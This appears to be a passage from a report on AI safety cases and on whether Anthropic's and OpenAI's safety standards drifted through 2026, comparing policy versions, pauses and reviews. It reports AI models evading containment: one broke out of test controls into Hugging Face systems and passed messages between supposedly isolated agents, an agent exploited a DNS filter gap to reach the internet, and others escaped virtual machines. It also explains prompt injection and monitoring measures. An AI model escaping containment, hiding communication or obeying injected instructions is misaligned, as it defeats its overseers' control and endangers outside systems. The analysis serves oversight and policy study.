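The rules above determine when a company can rely on an old assessment instead of writing a full new one. Even a new assessment that looks complete can rely on precedent. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that the argument in a safety case must be defensible for a particular use. The main claim of such an argument can be a comparison, as in the "no worse than baseline" arguments that Lee and colleagues describe. Perhaps more often, a team will reuse parts of an earlier case.

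The April model's approval depended on weak test results and a good filter. If the company had written a safety case for it, the team working on the October model might want to reuse three parts:

| Part of the April case | Can the October team reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Tests showed that the model gave novices little help with weapons | No, because the new model scores higher |
| The filter caught most dangerous requests | Partly. The filter is the same, but someone could divide a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps for a model that works alone |
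| Staff could respond to alerts in time | Only if they can keep up with a model that acts for hours without waiting for a person |

Reusing evidence from a predecessor model is often reasonable. A team shouldn't have to retest a filter on a kind of request that the filter and the new model both handle as before. But readers of the new document may assume that the team examined everything again. They need to know which evidence comes from the new model, which comes from its predecessor, and why the older evidence still applies.

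### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI began to apply the idea to training in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results, and it can learn to get rewards in ways nobody intended. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

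It cited the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the cause. That complexity is also a reason for caution about analogies between AI models. An engineer who replaces a steel beam with a slightly longer one can calculate the effect, but if new behavior can appear unexpectedly as models become more capable, a predecessor's safe training run is weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

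According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines call for safety cases to cover three areas: training that discourages bad behavior, containment of the model in a closed computing environment, and live monitoring. The review then has several steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A colleague outside the training team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk.
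3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.

The dissent report makes someone clearly responsible for questioning comparisons with earlier runs. In the October board's three-day review, by contrast, a member who doubted the comparison with April would have had to volunteer to hold up the approval. A dissenter may still go easy on a colleague's project, especially if the last five runs ended without trouble.

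卜's account does not mention any rule about relying on an earlier safety case. Training teams will probably do so anyway, since successive runs may use the same containment system and monitoring software. One flaw could therefore undermine several safety cases. The guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs when someone discovers a problem that might invalidate a case, such as a new security hole. To do this, OpenAI needs to know which runs rely on which safeguards.

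Evidence about containment, for example, can become outdated even if the environment tested hasn't changed. If a model spends weeks in a closed environment and never gets out, that shows only that the environment could hold that model. A more capable successor may find a hole that was there all along.

### From staff use to public release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, staff use and public release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. The safeguards focus first on containing the model, then on testing its behavior and watching it closely, and finally on preventing large-scale misuse and misbehavior.

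These reviews use a model's behavior in one setting to predict its behavior in another. If employees have used a model for a month without trouble, reviewers may infer that it will also behave well for customers. This avoids comparing models with different abilities, and real use can reveal faults that short tests miss. But customers will ask for things that employees never tried, and some will deliberately attack the safeguards.

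The difference in scale matters even if customers behave like employees. If staff complete 10,000 independent sessions without a serious incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious incidents is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million public sessions a day would produce 3,000 serious incidents daily. The staff trial might therefore be good evidence that the model is safe enough for more staff use without showing that it is safe enough for the public.

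A separate review at each stage helps if reviewers ask what is new in the next setting. They would need to examine the safeguards behind a record without incidents. If the model behaved well because engineers read its logs every day, that record can't justify releasing it without that monitoring.

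## Have AI companies' safety standards drifted?

An AI company's safety standard has drifted if the same evidence would now lead to a laxer decision than before, even though the company never announced a change. Each model produces somewhat different evidence, so one way to look for drift is to imagine a model with a fixed set of test results and compare what the company's rules would have required for it in 2023 with what they would require today.

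Outsiders have four main sources for answering that:

- the companies' written policies, sometimes with a log of changes;
- system cards, the reports that companies publish with a new model about its tests and safeguards;
- incidents that companies disclose or victims discover;
- statements by current and former employees.

Outsiders rarely see individual decisions. Companies don't normally publish the objections their reviewers dismissed or the earlier approvals they relied on. A company could therefore keep a strict policy and apply it more loosely each year, and nobody could tell from reading the policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate the company's safety, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*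 (2026).

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for preventing catastrophic harm from its models, in September 2023. It was the first policy of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is version 2.2, and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.0. Most of the information on other versions comes from a public log kept by Anthropic (2026) and from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy research organization GovAI.

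| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Updates to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is a full assessment due? | At least every three months | When a model is notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements | Every three to six months, in a Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones | Version 3.4 requires a separate analysis of a model significantly more capable than those already analyzed |
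| What if safeguards aren't ready? | Pause development and release | Act promptly to bring the risk down to an acceptable level in the meantime | No promise to pause; explain in a Risk Report why going ahead is justified | Version 3.1 says Anthropic remains free to pause |
| Who judges? | Anthropic, with a Responsible Scaling Officer overseeing compliance | The same, with some input from outside experts | Anthropic, with approval by two governing bodies or outside review in some cases | Version 3.2 lets one of those bodies request outside review |

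In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the testing interval in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from three months to six. It admitted at the same time that it had finished its latest tests three days late. Anthropic said it made the change because hurried testing gives poorer results. This is plausible, since testers who don't draw out a model's full abilities will underestimate it, and Anthropic admitted that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques for drawing them out. But a longer interval also gives a model more time to improve between tests.

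The original policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would raise an alarm well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and said its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It changed the policy to acknowledge this. In both cases, the company fell short of its own rule and then changed the rule to be closer to its practice. This would have been drift if Anthropic had said nothing, but it published the shortfalls along with the new rules, so outsiders could judge whether the new rules were good enough.

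Version 2.2 also had a useful protection against gradual change. It compared each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, and required another after a fourfold gain in effective compute (a measure of training in terms of computing power). Several small gains would therefore add up. The current wording makes this less certain, since similar models can share an analysis.

Anthropic still judges its own models, though it has added some checks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must approve the Risk Report if the company justifies a decision partly by marginal risk. A third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. But version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Williams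 and Freund wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" in other cases.

### The promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. In principle, Anthropic could now publish a report concluding that a model's risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway.

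Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. According to Williams and Freund, the company also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

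Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but came to see the new version more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a stricter one that the company wouldn't follow. They noted that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and would now explain its decisions in more detail. Still, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

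Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe the old promise was binding, which gives them less reason to trust the new ones. Some also say the old promise was stronger than the company now suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from implied promises to pause.

The argument about competition may justify the new policy, but the standard is still looser than before. The old policy implied that Anthropic would hold back a model that needed safeguards the company couldn't yet provide, and the new one lets it go ahead. Anthropic announced this change. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but outsiders can't check whether it follows this rule, because no decision to continue could break it.

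Version 3.0 does set a fixed baseline for one important safeguard. Anthropic promises that its filters against chemical and biological weapons will remain at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. This rules out the slow decline in the invented filter example, but protection could still weaken if attackers improve.

### A limit that became hard to rule out

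Anthropic may have come closest to drift in how it handled models that can do AI research. Under version 2.2, a model reached the first limit if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. If testers couldn't show that a model was below a limit, the company would treat the model as having passed it.

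On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this limit. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Although it had concluded that the model was below the limit, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

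Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the limit with a much higher one, set at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For example, a model that could replace a junior researcher without doubling the pace of progress would have needed an affirmative case in January but not in March. At the higher limit, Anthropic now only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic announced this loosening too, and it is partly offset by the new Risk Reports, which may cover some of what an affirmative case would have.

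The decision about Opus 4.6 is harder to classify. As models came closer to the limit, Anthropic's staff may have gradually accepted weaker evidence that a model was still below it. That would be drift, even though Anthropic's openness about the difficulty counts against deliberate evasion. To find out, someone would have to compare the evidence staff accepted for Opus 4.6 with what they accepted for earlier models.

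A clarification in April raises a similar problem. Readers had pointed out that the new limit could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or overall progress in AI capabilities, and Anthropic said it meant overall progress. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic said the edit didn't significantly change the policy, which is true if its staff had always read the limit that way.

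### Clauses that depend on rivals

The early versions already contained an exception for competition. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much easier to use by allowing it if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger levels, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the new clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. The clause was published in a footnote, but few readers seem to have understood how much the promise to pause depended on it.

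OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. If a model reaches the top level, "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

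Under the clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall danger of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version. If OpenAI follows them, any use of the clause will be an announced loosening rather than drift.

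Such clauses rely on marginal risk, which lets one company's model become a precedent for everyone else. Suppose company A releases a model with weak safeguards, B lowers its safeguards to slightly above A's, and C then lowers its own to slightly above B's. B and C can each truthfully say that they are still more careful than the company they followed. The least careful company has lowered the standard for all three, though nobody considered whether the total risk was acceptable.

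Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. It now promises less but will go further if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. For example, it only recommends that the industry protect models from theft by the best government hackers. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and the cost is comparable.

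### How the changes compare

| Date | Change | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic doubles the time allowed between tests | Announced loosening |
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its exception for competitors | Loosening, published in a footnote |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust to a less careful rival | Announced loosening, not necessarily used |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard must stop | Announced loosening |
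| May 2025 | Anthropic applies its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model as a precaution | Tightening |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause and raises its limit for AI research | Announced loosening |
| February 2026 | Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models | Tightening of disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies what doubling AI progress means | Unclear |
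| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Tightening of oversight |
| August 2026 | OpenAI monitors many more training runs and tests | Tightening |
| November 2026 | OpenAI describes a safety review before wider use by staff | Tightening |

None of these changes is clearly drift, but that was almost inevitable because the list includes only what the companies published. The loosened rules mostly concern what a company will do in the future, while the tightened ones mostly concern protections already in use. A company may find it easier to promise safeguards it doesn't yet have to put in place, and then reconsider when it has to do so.

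### Did tighter rules come before or after trouble?

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. It couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it acted as though the model could. This followed the old policy as written, and no known attack had forced the company to act. But only eight days before putting these demanding safeguards into effect, Anthropic had loosened the security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered.

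OpenAI also acted before harm occurred in some cases. In June 2026 it tightened its biology controls as its models approached the top danger level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. In August it slowed work on an unreleased model, Astra, because of early signs that it could carry out exceptionally dangerous cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model over such concerns. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and said this required stronger safeguards.

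OpenAI's changes to containment and monitoring mostly came after something had gone wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access while it developed better ones.

A much more serious incident took place that July, when an OpenAI research model in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model had also written files to an internal software service, using it as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞.

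OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI said it had previously focused its monitoring on employees' use of its most capable models and on major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The Hugging Face breach began in a test, which fell into neither category. The company now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that gave tools to models at least as capable as its Sol model, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power used to run them.

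The narrower monitoring wasn't necessarily drift. OpenAI may have applied the same rule throughout, while its models became capable of serious damage in places the rule didn't cover. The company also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Most of that document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause.

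### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent training on search tasks reached the live internet, though the company had meant to give it only a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter for domain name lookups and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

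IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, but the second held, since monitors noticed the behavior within 15 minutes.

The response was slower than OpenAI's August rules would suggest. Under those rules, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. 日本時事新聞 reports that a person began checking the September alert three minutes after it appeared, but that staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. Perhaps the alert had a lower priority, or stopping the run took a long time. If neither was true, the company missed its own deadline a month after announcing it.

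One late response is a lapse, but it would be drift if staff kept stopping runs late and came to regard two hours as normal. OpenAI's new central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps with slow shutdowns, but it doesn't help if people spend two hours deciding whether to give the order.

The pause is evidence against drift. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA responded to damaged seals largely by deciding that such damage was acceptable. Although OpenAI's agent had done no great harm, the company didn't accept its limited internet access and strengthened containment before resuming frontier training. OpenAI's own models also attacked the new barriers before training resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks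 that were supposed to be isolated.

By November OpenAI also required a safety review before wider use by employees, at which point a model can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. OpenAI first tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect misbehavior. 日本時事新聞 traces the stricter requirements to the July breach.

| Stricter measure | What prompted it | Had something already gone wrong? |
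|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Tests couldn't rule out serious help with weapons | No |
| OpenAI's biology controls, June 2026 | Models approached the top danger level | No known incident |
| OpenAI's suspension of staff access, July 2026 | New failures in limited use by employees | Yes |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August 2026 | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Partly |
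| OpenAI's pause of September 20 to October 1, 2026 | An agent reached the internet | Yes |
| OpenAI's review before wider staff use, November 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | Yes |

With only six measures, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it has a plausible explanation. Both companies had written limits for dangerous knowledge and skills, so a test result could trigger a decision before anyone got hurt. Their policies were less developed for what a model might do inside the company, and OpenAI discovered several of those dangers through a model's actual behavior. Better rules after an incident are a sign of learning, but the incident also means that earlier reviews had approved arrangements that weren't safe enough.

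### David Robinson's account

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left in autumn 2026 after three and a half years there. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He repeated to NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

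Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he argued this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

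Both could be right. Suppose OpenAI's improvements reduce serious failures from four to one per million uses, while the number of uses grows tenfold. The standard for each use has risen, but total failures are two and a half times as high. If each failure can also do more damage, the overall danger can keep growing even as the company tightens its rules.

Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI prepared for launches. His testimony supports the claim that OpenAI's standard was too low, and that deadlines made careful work difficult. It is weaker evidence that the standard had fallen, because in the published accounts he doesn't describe two similar models that OpenAI treated differently, or a test that reviewers once required and later dropped. Employees who think their company is careful enough are also less likely to resign and write about it, so a few departures can't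 show what most of the staff believe.

### Prompt injection and normalization of deviance

The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a more direct claim of drift in December 2025. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. An assistant that can send messages might then forward private files to the attacker. No known defense reliably stops this, but companies still connect AI systems to untrusted text and let them take important actions.

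Rehberger called this normalization of deviance, borrowing the term from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), software developer Simon Willison quotes Rehberger's argument that companies relax or skip human oversight because nothing usually goes wrong and "it worked last time", then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison shared the worry and wondered whether anyone would care until an attack caused real economic harm.

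The feedback Rehberger describes fits Vaughan's account well. At NASA, each safe return of the shuttle became a reason to accept more damage. In some ways the argument is even stronger for AI, because AI systems face attackers who can choose when to strike, and the shuttle's rubber seals did not. An attacker may ignore an AI assistant while it handles restaurant bookings and strike once it can make bank transfers. A long period without attacks may therefore show only that there was little worth stealing.

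But Vaughan's term also requires that the group once held the standard itself. NASA's engineers had originally expected no damage to the seals. Many companies that sell AI assistants may never have required them to resist prompt injection before release. They violated what Rehberger and other security experts regard as good practice, which may be reckless, but if they never had such a rule, they didn't drift from it. A company that knows about the flaw, warns its customers and releases the product anyway has made a deliberate trade-off.

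The term fits better where a company once required a person to approve every important action and then let more and more of them through unchecked, though even that could be a deliberate change. OpenAI generally expects employees using its coding agent to turn on a tool that refers risky-looking actions back to them, according to 日本時事新聞. Such a tool can be a sensible alternative to having a person approve every action, as long as someone measures how many dangerous actions it misses. If employees stopped reading the requests because the previous hundred had been harmless, that would be much closer to what happened at NASA.

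Rehberger's argument, as Willison presents it, describes a general tendency but doesn't measure it. A researcher could test it by choosing one product and recording, for each version, which actions needed human approval, how often people refused, and what reason the company gave for each change.

### The missing decisions

The public record shows that Anthropic has loosened some of its promises, that OpenAI has given itself permission to loosen its own, and that both have strengthened safeguards they actually use. It doesn't show that standards have drifted at either company. The best candidates for drift are Anthropic's increasingly subjective judgments about AI research and OpenAI's slow response in September, and both have innocent explanations.

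The record also doesn't show that standards held steady. OpenAI's framework lets senior leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but an outsider can't tell from the framework how often they have done so. If they rejected one recommendation in 2025 and ten in 2026, the written policy would look the same in both years. The Navy's expired certificates could be counted because someone kept a list of them. An outsider would need a similar list from an AI company, with the evidence behind each decision, to tell whether its reviewers now accept what they would once have refused.

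## What keeps past approvals from lowering the standard?

A safety board can keep using its past approvals without letting its standard slip, but it needs a safeguard against each cause of drift. For example, comparing every new filter with the first one stops small losses from adding up, but it won't reveal a danger that nobody tested the first one for. The safeguards range from looking up an old test result to commissioning an outside investigation that takes months.

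### Keeping the first case as the standard

Anthropic promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This fixed baseline could be only a minimum, or it could also require the company to keep later improvements. If the first classifiers missed 1% of attacks and a later version missed 0.4%, the looser reading would let the company go back to missing 1%. But the same part of the policy also promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", which seems to rule that out. The stricter reading is safer because it protects improvements. In the simulations of diagnostic software, a rule tied only to a poor first version let later versions slip back toward it.

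Attackers also improve, so new classifiers can outperform old ones even as protection gets weaker. Anthropic can rerun its first classifiers against this year's attacks, whereas drug researchers often can't ethically give patients a placebo again. But if the first classifiers originally missed 1% of attacks and now miss 8%, while the current ones miss 7%, the company has kept its promise even though its protection is much weaker than it was at first. A fixed limit on the share of current attacks that get through would reveal this decline.

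Such tests have become easier to repeat. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with its bug bounties from April to September 2026, which paid outsiders to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was to match or exceed what all the participants could find together, and Anthropic said in October that it had met this goal. Running the same system against the first classifiers and the current ones would test the promise directly.

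Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline to define a dangerous level of help with new kinds of weapons. It asks what a well-funded team could do with the model that would require a rare expert if, for example, only the AI models of 2023 existed. Like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, this keeps a new model from seeming harmless just because it is slightly more capable than last year's.

Using a fixed baseline takes a board very little time, because members only have to compare the new result with a different old one. But if the test has changed since the old result was recorded, someone also has to run the new test on the old product.

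### Limits on which approvals count

A board can also restrict which earlier approvals an applicant may cite. This makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison, and it can stop a bad approval from supporting later ones.

European railways have a detailed rule of this kind, in Regulation 402/2013. A company that makes a significant change to a railway has to identify the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable. It can follow a recognized code of practice, estimate the risk directly, or compare the new system with an existing one, called a reference system. The reference system must meet four conditions:

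- It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country where the new system will operate.
- It has similar functions and similar connections to other systems.
- It operates in a similar way.
- It operates in a similar environment.

The reference system's safety measures also become requirements for the new system, according to the course notes *Use of reference system*. If the two systems differ, the company has to show that the new one is at least as safe or add measures to deal with the difference.

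The first condition is stricter than American device law, which let manufacturers cite old products that the FDA had never reviewed. A similar condition for medical devices might have kept the early metal hips, which surgeons had abandoned, out of the chain of precedents for later ones.

The railway regulation requires a company to follow the full process only for a significant change, so the company might be tempted to divide a big change into several small ones. When it judges whether a change is significant, it must therefore also consider recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant. An AI board could adopt this rule almost word for word. If it approved a slightly weaker filter in May and a new software tool in July, it would have to consider both when judging a change in October.

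European railways are very safe, but they have many other protections, so their record doesn't show how much this rule contributes. The studies of medical device recalls are better evidence that bad reference cases matter.

The EU's Code of Practice has similar conditions for AI developers that want to skip some duties because a new model resembles an old one. But developers also use earlier models as evidence in full assessments, where those conditions don't apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies across most situations, that the company has failed to notice. The argument has four supports:

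| Support for the claim | How unlikely Anthropic thinks it makes hidden misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Direct assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Anthropic thus gives its experience with earlier models the same rating as its direct assessment of the new ones. It also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make the earlier models a poor guide. Conditions like those used for railways would require the company to explain which earlier models count, whether they worked as independently as the new ones, and whether it would still approve them today.

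Checking a citation takes a few hours if someone keeps a list of approvals and the problems that later came up. Withdrawing a reference case takes longer, because the board also has to find every decision that relied on it. The FDA struggled to do this with thousands of devices. An AI company with a few dozen models should find it much easier.

### A full review every few releases

In a full reassessment, the board examines the current product as if it had never approved an earlier one. The board can then find hazards that nobody considered the first time, or that arose from a combination of unrelated changes.

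Suppose the board in the ten-release example fully reassesses every third release and approves it only if the filter's failure rate is within 0.5 percentage points of the original rate. It compares each of the other releases with the one before, and each time the company lets the failure rate rise by the full amount allowed. The table shows the share of dangerous requests that get through the filter.

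| Release | No full reassessment | Full reassessment every third release | Every release compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

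By the tenth release, the filter misses 2% of dangerous requests instead of 6%, and it never misses more than 2.5%. If the original failure rate is *f*₀, the allowance is *m* and the board reassesses every *k* releases, the failure rate can't exceed *f*₀ + *km*. If the board reassessed every six releases, the rate in this example could reach at most 4%.

These figures depend on the limit the board applies when it reassesses. Suppose it measures a failure rate of 2.5% at the third release, finds that tolerable and makes it the new baseline. The rate can still reach 6% by the tenth release, however carefully the board tests the filter. For a loss the board already measures, comparing every release with the original limits that loss better than full reassessment and takes less work. Full reassessment is worth the extra work mainly for dangers that routine comparisons don't measure.

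Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. If it released a new model each month, it would reassess the risk every three to six releases. Each report must also describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the last one and how they affect the risk. This could expose a gradual decline if the company notices it.

Regular reporting can expose problems, but not always quickly. Anthropic's August report, which ran to 186 pages, disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers that had lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February report had evidently missed the gap. The Nimrod safety case failed in a similar way, because a long new document doesn't guarantee that anyone has rechecked everything.

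### Stating when an approval ends

A board can write down its reasons for an approval and the conditions under which the approval will lapse. For the April model, it might have written:

- The approval covers only tasks that a person supervises.
- It lapses if the model's score on the weapons tests rises by more than two points.
- It lapses if testers find an attack that gets more than 2% of dangerous requests past the filter.

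The first condition would have ruled out October's three-day approval without anyone having to be brave enough to point out that April was different.

Measure 7.2 of the EU's Code requires something like this. In its report to the AI Office, a developer must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Outsiders may never see these conditions, since the Code doesn't always require a public summary.

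Conditions can also let an approval cover later products without a new review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an example in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. This kind of approval sets a precedent with written limits, which leaves less room to stretch it later.

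A dynamic safety case goes further by checking the conditions against live data. The engineers Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015, because a safety case written before a system goes into use can become outdated without anyone noticing. It works in four steps:

1. The developer lists the assumptions on which the safety case depends.
2. It chooses a measurement and a limit for each assumption.
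3. It collects the measurements while the system is in use.
4. If a measurement crosses its limit, a named person must fix the problem, narrow the approved use or withdraw the approval.

Suppose the October model's safety case assumes that staff respond to serious alerts within 30 minutes. If the typical response time rises to 45 minutes, the safety case no longer supports the approval, even if nothing bad has happened. The Navy's expired certifications would have triggered this kind of alarm in 2016.

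There is little evidence so far that dynamic safety cases prevent accidents. OpenAI's September pause is an encouraging but partial example, since the company stopped training after its monitors showed that an assumption in its safety case was false. But live data help only if they arrive in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in an October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward, and added a week later that this had already happened. A limit therefore sometimes has to apply to what a company expects as well as to what it has measured, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research does.

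Writing the conditions takes perhaps half a day while the discussion is fresh but is much harder years later, as the team that tried to summarize old ethics decisions found. Live monitoring takes far more work, but a company that already monitors its models for other reasons can reuse much of the data.

### Someone to argue against approval

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for inviting confirmation bias. A team asked to show that a system is safe will tend to collect favorable evidence and explain away the rest. Leveson thinks safety engineers are most useful when they try to show that the system is unsafe.

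The Nimrod safety case supports her view, since the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Comparing a new model with one already approved can encourage the same bias. A product team that hopes to call its new model "comparable" to April's will find similarities more easily than differences.

Defenders of safety cases have responded by changing how people write and review them. Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what might go wrong. Some engineers include doubts in the argument itself. For each claim, they list the ways it could be false, known as defeaters, and the evidence that rules out each one.

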